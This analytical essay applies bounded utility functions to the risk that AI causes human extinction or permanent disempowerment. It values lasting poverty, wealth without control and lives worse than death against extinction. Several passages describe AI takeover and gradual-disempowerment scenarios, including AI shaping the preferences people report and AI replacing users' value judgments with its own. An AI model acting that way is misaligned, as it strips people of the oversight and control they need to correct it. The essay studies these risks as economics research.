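In 2021 the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that it is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting some other unappealing conclusion. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life, who can swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has about 2 chances in 10^22 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. To avoid this result, one must either refuse one of the swaps or deny that if B is better than A, and C is better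 than B, then C is better than A.

Someone with bounded utility who is near the ceiling will refuse to risk what they have for a much larger gain, even at good odds. With a ceiling of 100 centuries and the function above, a guaranteed future of 500 centuries has 99.3% of the greatest possible value. Society would refuse any gamble with more than a 0.7% chance of immediate extinction, even if the alternative were a future a million times longer. Those who worry about reckless AI development may welcome this. But it also means that the difference between 500 centuries and 500 million hardly matters, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks each future life counts.

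There is also an argument that unbounded utility is irrational. In 2021 Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs examined people who value the St Petersburg game above any prize it can give. Anyone whose utility has no ceiling must do so if the prizes are units of utility. After playing and seeing their prize, such people would always prefer to exchange it for a new game, so they would give something up to avoid finding out what they had won. Russell and Isaacs trace this to the violation of a principle that expected utility theorists accept for finite numbers of outcomes, and that Russell and Isaacs extend to infinite lists of outcomes. Bounded utility satisfies the extended principle.

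### What the ceiling costs

With most bounded functions, the best choice today depends on the welfare of people nobody can affect. Take the function X/(100 + |X|), where X is total welfare, which stays between −1 and 1, and compare a sure gain of 100 with a 60% chance of gaining 300. If past lives add nothing to the total, the sure gain is better, at 0.50 against 0.45. If past lives add 1,000, the gamble is better, at 0.921 against 0.917. A government using such a function would therefore need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing its AI policy. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson made this objection in a 2022 defence of fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar one about people in distant places.

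The function of Bommier and colleagues avoids the objection. If the past adds a fixed amount to X, every difference between possible futures shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Apart from a straight line, an exponential is the only smooth function with this property. But an exponential is bounded above and not below. If X can be negative, because the future might contain vast suffering, the function falls without limit, and a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh everything else. So an analyst who wants to rule out fanaticism about both gains and losses has to accept that the past can affect the ranking.

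A ceiling on the total also brings back the conflict between society's judgment and its members' judgments. Petra Kosonen showed in a 2022 doctoral thesis that a society that adds up welfare but applies a bounded function to the sum will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. For example, a hundred people might choose between 2 units each for certain and a single coin toss that gives everyone either 5 units or nothing. The units already account for each person's attitude to risk, so everyone prefers the coin toss, which has an expected welfare of 2.5 units each. With a ceiling of 100 units and the exponential function, the sure option is worth 86 and the coin toss 50, so society chooses the sure option.

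These problems make a ceiling on the total a much more controversial assumption than a ceiling on one person's enjoyment of consumption, which Jones and Weitzman needed only for ordinary economic reasons. The problems don't show that a ceiling on the total is wrong, because unbounded totals lead to fanaticism and to the failures that Russell and Isaacs describe.

### Is extinction a small loss if the total has a ceiling?

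With a ceiling of 100 centuries and an extinction risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth about 91 centuries under the exponential function, compared with 999 without a ceiling. Extinction is then a much smaller loss, but a 1% chance of it is still an expected loss of almost a century of everyone's welfare. If this century's risk comes from AI and later risk is low, the ceiling removes the most extreme conclusions about prevention, but the case for it remains very strong.

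If the ceiling also covered past lives, and they had already used up most of it, the loss would look small in absolute terms. But the cost of preventing extinction would look smaller too. With the exponential function, both shrink in the same proportion, so society should pay as much as before.

The ceiling would have to be very low for extinction to count as a small loss compared with everything else. Suppose it equals ten years of everyone's welfare. People now alive have perhaps forty years left on average, so with the exponential function their deaths alone count for 98% of the greatest possible loss, and the loss of future generations adds almost nothing. Under this ceiling, those forty years are worth less than ten. People who demand extra pay for small risks of death place a far higher value on their remaining lives, so adopting a ceiling that low would mean overruling them.

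## Do the bounds hold for permanent disempowerment?

Every bound described so far limits either how much people can lose by becoming poorer or how much they can lose by dying. Under permanent disempowerment, people may go on living for centuries and be richer than anyone is now. Whether the bounds still hold depends on how people live after they lose control.

### What people would lose

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) treats the loss of humanity's potential as what all existential catastrophes have in common. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise group extinction with any equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. If a dystopia is that bad, an economist can assign it the same loss as extinction and reuse the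 earlier formulas. But many futures now called disempowerment would not be that bad, at least at first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. States that live on oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens than states that live on taxes. Using one institution to repair another may not help, because a government that shares out the profits of AI protects people who have lost their wages but also gains power over them.

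*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. People who delegate decisions to AI but can still replace it are not permanently disempowered in this sense.

The sceptical online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that wages might vanish without people losing economic power, because humans own the capital and would receive its income, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The author expects a few owners and officials to end up with extreme power, and guesses that this is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that does what its developers intend. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it offers little comfort to people who own no capital. Even owners would depend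 on the state to enforce their property rights when it no longer needed them, and without wages they would have nothing to fall back on if it stopped.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed human workers, much of the argument would fail.

### Lasting poverty

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for a future in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop producing goods people need because other customers pay more.

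This is a loss of consumption, the kind of loss bounded utility functions were designed for. With η at 2, living on half of today's consumption lowers utility by 1 unit a year, which equals the value of a whole year's consumption at today's marginal utility. Someone with forty years left therefore loses 40 units, compared with 100 for death if λ, Weitzman's value-of-life cap, is 100.

This comparison takes λ as the value of all forty remaining years, so each year is worth 2.5 units. Weitzman defined λ for death within one period of his model, so he had no reason to divide it up. If a cap of 100 instead applied to each year separately, the loss from forty years of destitution could reach 4,000 units, forty times the loss from dying.

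The three HARA functions compared earlier agree with CRRA utility about moderate poverty. Over forty years, they give these losses:

| Lasting consumption (today = 1) | CRRA, η = 2 | HARA, η = 4, ν = 0.25 | HARA, η = 2.1, ν = 0.024 | HARA, η = 2.01, ν = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 360 | 134 | 286 | 350 |
| 0 | infinite | 187 | about 1,040 | about 8,400 |

The bounded functions differ by a factor of about 45 at zero consumption, by a factor of less than 3 at a tenth of today's consumption, and hardly at all at half. Nobody survives for long on zero consumption, so the bottom row doesn't describe lasting poverty. The choice of bound therefore matters little for lasting poverty, though it mattered a lot when extinction was treated as zero consumption.

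In the middle row, all four functions make life on a tenth of today's consumption worse than death, which is another sign that η = 2 and λ = 100 don't fit together for large losses. The table is not evidence that poor people would be better off dead.

Bounding marginal utility limits the loss in each year but not the number of years. If the world stays at half of today's consumption and the future is not discounted, the loss grows without limit, by the equivalent of one year of consumption per living person each year. If there is instead a 2% chance each year that the poverty ends, the expected loss is about 50 years of consumption for each member of a constant population. At a 0.1% chance, it is about 1,000 years. How long disempowerment lasts therefore matters more than the shape of the utility function.

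Growing richer beforehand would not make people willing to pay a larger share of their consumption to prevent this outcome. Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes as cuts of a fixed percentage in consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the share people would pay to avoid such a cut doesn't depend on how rich they are. If η is 2, people would permanently give up a share p/(1 + p) of consumption to remove a probability p of a permanent halving, which is 9% when p is 10%. The share they would pay to prevent extinction does rise as they get richer, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model. The share they would pay to prevent permanent poverty would rise only if poverty meant a fall to some fixed low level, which would be a larger percentage cut for richer people.

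Consumption may also be hard to measure in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that entertainment and pleasant drugs might become very cheap while some necessities became impossible to buy. A statistician who added up consumption at market prices could then report that people were better off than before.

### Rich and powerless

Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people keep their wealth, or even gain from economic growth through shares or government payments, but lose influence over what the economy does. More and more of its output might go to purposes that matter to no human. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's.

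A utility function that depends only on consumption can't count the loss of power itself as a harm. With η at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption adds 0.9 units a year, so a disempowered person with forty years left gains 36 units, out of a maximum of 40 from any amount of wealth. A planner with this function would pay to bring about this outcome rather than to prevent it. Neither a floor nor a cap on marginal utility would change this, because consumption never falls in this scenario.

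To count the loss, the analyst has to give control its own place in the utility function, and so has to decide what control means. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which covers much of the poverty described above. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

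Disenfranchisement is a loss for humanity as a whole but may not be one for most people. By Bales's definition, humanity still has influence if a single dictator makes every decision. An ordinary citizen of that dictatorship has almost no influence, and would lose little if an AI replaced the dictator. Bales leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment is and allows that some might be desirable, contrasting a cruel dictator's loss of control with the loss of democratic control.

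Suppose that people do value control, and that at today's income a person would give up a share s of their consumption every year to keep it. How much extra wealth would make up for losing it depends on how control enters the formula. It may be a separate good that adds to utility, like the climate damages that Weitzman subtracted directly from welfare. Or losing it may make everything people consume less enjoyable, as if they had lost the share s of their consumption. With η at 2, the two assumptions give very different answers:

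| Share of consumption a person would give up to keep control | Consumption that makes up for losing it, if control is a separate good | The same, if losing control is like losing that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 times today's | 1.11 times today's |
| 30% | 1.75 times | 1.43 times |
| 45% | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | no amount is enough | 2 times |

The ceiling on utility explains the bottom row. Unlimited wealth adds only 1 unit a year, and someone who would give up half their consumption to keep control values control at exactly 1 unit a year. With log utility, which has no ceiling, the last column would apply under both assumptions. So a ceiling again favours caution, provided that money can't replace control.

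### What is control worth?

Economists have some evidence on how much people value making their own decisions. In a laboratory experiment that Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published in 2014, subjects could keep the right to make a choice or hand it to someone else. On average, they wanted about 17% more money than the choice was worth to them before they would give it up. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that the median self-employed American man earned 35% less after ten years in business than he would have earned as an employee. If independence were the whole explanation, he would be giving up that 35% to have it. By the calculation above, compensating him for losing his independence would take a little more than twice his consumption if independence were a separate good, and about one and a half times if it were not.

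These figures may be too high because self-employed people often understate their income, and some overestimate their prospects and would have preferred a salary. People who chose independence also probably value it more than others do. The figures may be too low because an employee can resign, whereas permanent disempowerment is irreversible.

Political control is harder to value in money. In 2000 Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people were happier in Swiss cantons where citizens could vote directly on more issues. Foreign residents, who can't vote, gained less, which suggested that some of the benefit came from taking part rather than from better policies. But in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues found no robust link after allowing for differences in language and religion between cantons. Even a robust link would only have shown how happiness differs between places with slightly more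 or less democracy.

Asking people who already live without control whether they mind would be a poor guide to how bad disempowerment would be. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) recalls that American defenders of slavery, such as the politician James Henry Hammond, described enslaved people as happy and content and concluded that there was no reason to free them. Even if the description had been true, it would not have justified slavery. The problem is worse with AI because it may help form the preferences that a survey measures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People who had lost this capacity might no longer want anything different.

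People disagree about how far this worry should go. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces their value judgments with its own, even if its intentions are good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-designed AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. That position makes sense if control is only a means to good outcomes. Even then, we would have to be confident that the AI will stay good, because if disempowerment is permanent, nobody could take control back.

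Control has value as insurance, and the ordinary bounds can account for that value. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control.

Suppose that disempowerment makes everyone ten times richer but adds a yearly chance h that everyone dies. With λ at 100, a year of today's life is worth 2.5 units and a year of the richer life is worth 3.4. Someone who has forty years left and cares only about themselves should accept disempowerment if h is below about 1.6%, even though that could mean nearly an even chance that everyone dies within those forty years. But if the risk of extinction under human control is 0.1% a year, someone who gives all later generations equal weight should refuse unless h is below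 0.036%.

So people who place no value on control for its own sake may still have a strong reason to keep it. How strong depends on λ and on how much they care about the future. The evidence on decision rights supports some additional value for control itself, but we can't tell from it whether that value is above or below 1 unit a year, the level at which the ceiling on utility would make it decisive.

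### Lives worse than death

Kulveit and colleagues also describe states that become hostile to the people they govern because they no longer need those people and see their wishes as a threat. In the worst such future, people might prefer to be dead.

Weitzman's model excludes outcomes worse than death. This was sensible for his purpose, since starvation kills. The value of a statistical life can't show how bad such outcomes could be, because it measures only how much better living is than dying.

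Health economists have had to value such states to compare treatments for terrible illnesses. They use a scale on which a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In a British study from 1993, interviewers asked about 3,000 members of the public to value states described by a short questionnaire called EQ-5D. The worst state, which combines confinement to bed, an inability to wash or dress, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, received a value of −0.594. A later English study using a more detailed version of the questionnaire gave its worst state −0.285.

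The first of these values depends on a bound that the researchers imposed. For a state that someone considered worse than death, the interviewer offered a choice between dying immediately and living for ten years, first in the bad state and then in full health for the last x years. A person who found the two options equally good was giving the bad state a value of

−x / (10 − x)

Someone who needed nine and three-quarter years of good health to make up for three months in the bad state therefore gave that state a value of −39. A few answers like this would have dominated the average. The researchers replaced the formula with −x/10, which can't go below −1.

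If a healthy year is worth 2.5 units, these values imply the following losses for someone who spends forty years in the state:

| Value of a year in the state (full health = 1) | Loss per year | Loss over forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dead) | 2.5 | 100 |
| −0.285 | 3.2 | 129 |
| −0.594 | 4.0 | 159 |
| −1 | 5 | 200 |
| −39 | 100 | 4,000 |

Four decades in the worst state are up to 60% worse than death under the published values and forty times worse under the uncapped formula. Weitzman's objection to bounded utility applies here too, because the answer depends on where the researcher sets the limit.

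Most of the people who gave these answers were imagining states they had never been in, and people who live with severe disability often rate their lives much higher. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 called themselves happy. But these people had support from families and carers that a hostile government would not provide. A questionnaire about mobility and pain also doesn't measure terror or captivity.

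Weitzman's floor would be right if everyone could choose death when life became unbearable, because nobody could then be forced to lose more than λ. It fails only if people are kept alive against their will, and that condition makes such a future less likely than poverty or powerlessness. Lasting misery seems to require a ruler, human or artificial, with a reason to keep its victims alive. Farmers keep animals in bad conditions because they want something from them, but an AI that had no use for people would more probably neglect them until they died.

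### Disempowerment compared with extinction

For people alive today, extinction is worse than lasting poverty at half of today's consumption, but forty years in the worst health state are worse than extinction. Wealth without power could be a gain or a loss, depending on the value of control.

These differences matter because the median answer of 10% in AI Impacts' survey covers both extinction and disempowerment. If all of that probability were extinction, the expected loss would be 10 units per person. If it were all lasting poverty at half of today's consumption, the expected loss would be 4 units. If it were all tenfold wealth and people placed no value on control, there would be an expected gain of 3.6 units. Applying λ to the whole 10% is justified only if the disempowerment it covers is about as bad as death.

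Counting future people can reverse the order. After extinction there are none, while under disempowerment they exist and bear the loss. Suppose that 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives, and that each of them lives 80 years. At today's standard, such a life is worth 200 units. On half of today's consumption it is worth 120, and in the health state valued at −0.594 it is worth about −119. The losses, in billions of units and including those of the 8 billion people now alive, are:

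| How future people count | Extinction | Lasting poverty | Lasting misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't count | 800 | 320 | 1,300 |
| They count only if they will exist | 800 | 8,320 | 33,200 |
| Every life adds its full value (total) | 20,800 | 8,320 | 33,200 |
| A life adds value only above 150 units (critical level) | 5,800 | 8,320 | 33,200 |

In the second row, never being born is no loss, but living in poverty is. Extinction is then worse than lasting poverty only until about 6 billion people have been born into poverty, which takes sixty years at 10 billion births a century. Under the total view, extinction stays two and a half times as bad as lasting poverty, however many people the future contains, because a poor life still adds 120 units. Under the critical-level view, lasting poverty is worse than extinction, because 120 is below the critical level and each poor life therefore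 lowers the total.

The second row is hard to defend because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Almost any change in people's lives affects who has children with whom and when, so different people would be born in a world that AI controls than in one that humans control. Someone born into lasting poverty, whose life is still worth living, can't claim to be worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise exist. So a person who holds that an outcome is bad only if it is worse for particular people has to ignore most of the 8,320 billion and return to the first row. To keep the second row, they must hold that a poor population is worse than a richer one made up of different people, but that having no population is no worse than having the richer one.

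This problem does not arise for lasting misery. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create lives worse than never having lived. Lasting misery is worse than extinction in every row, including the first.

On the total view, how much worse lasting misery is than extinction depends on the health economists' bound. With the published value of −0.594, it is 1.6 times as bad, so a small chance of it changes little. With the uncapped value of −39, it is 40 times as bad, so a 0.25% chance of it counts as much as a 10% chance of extinction.
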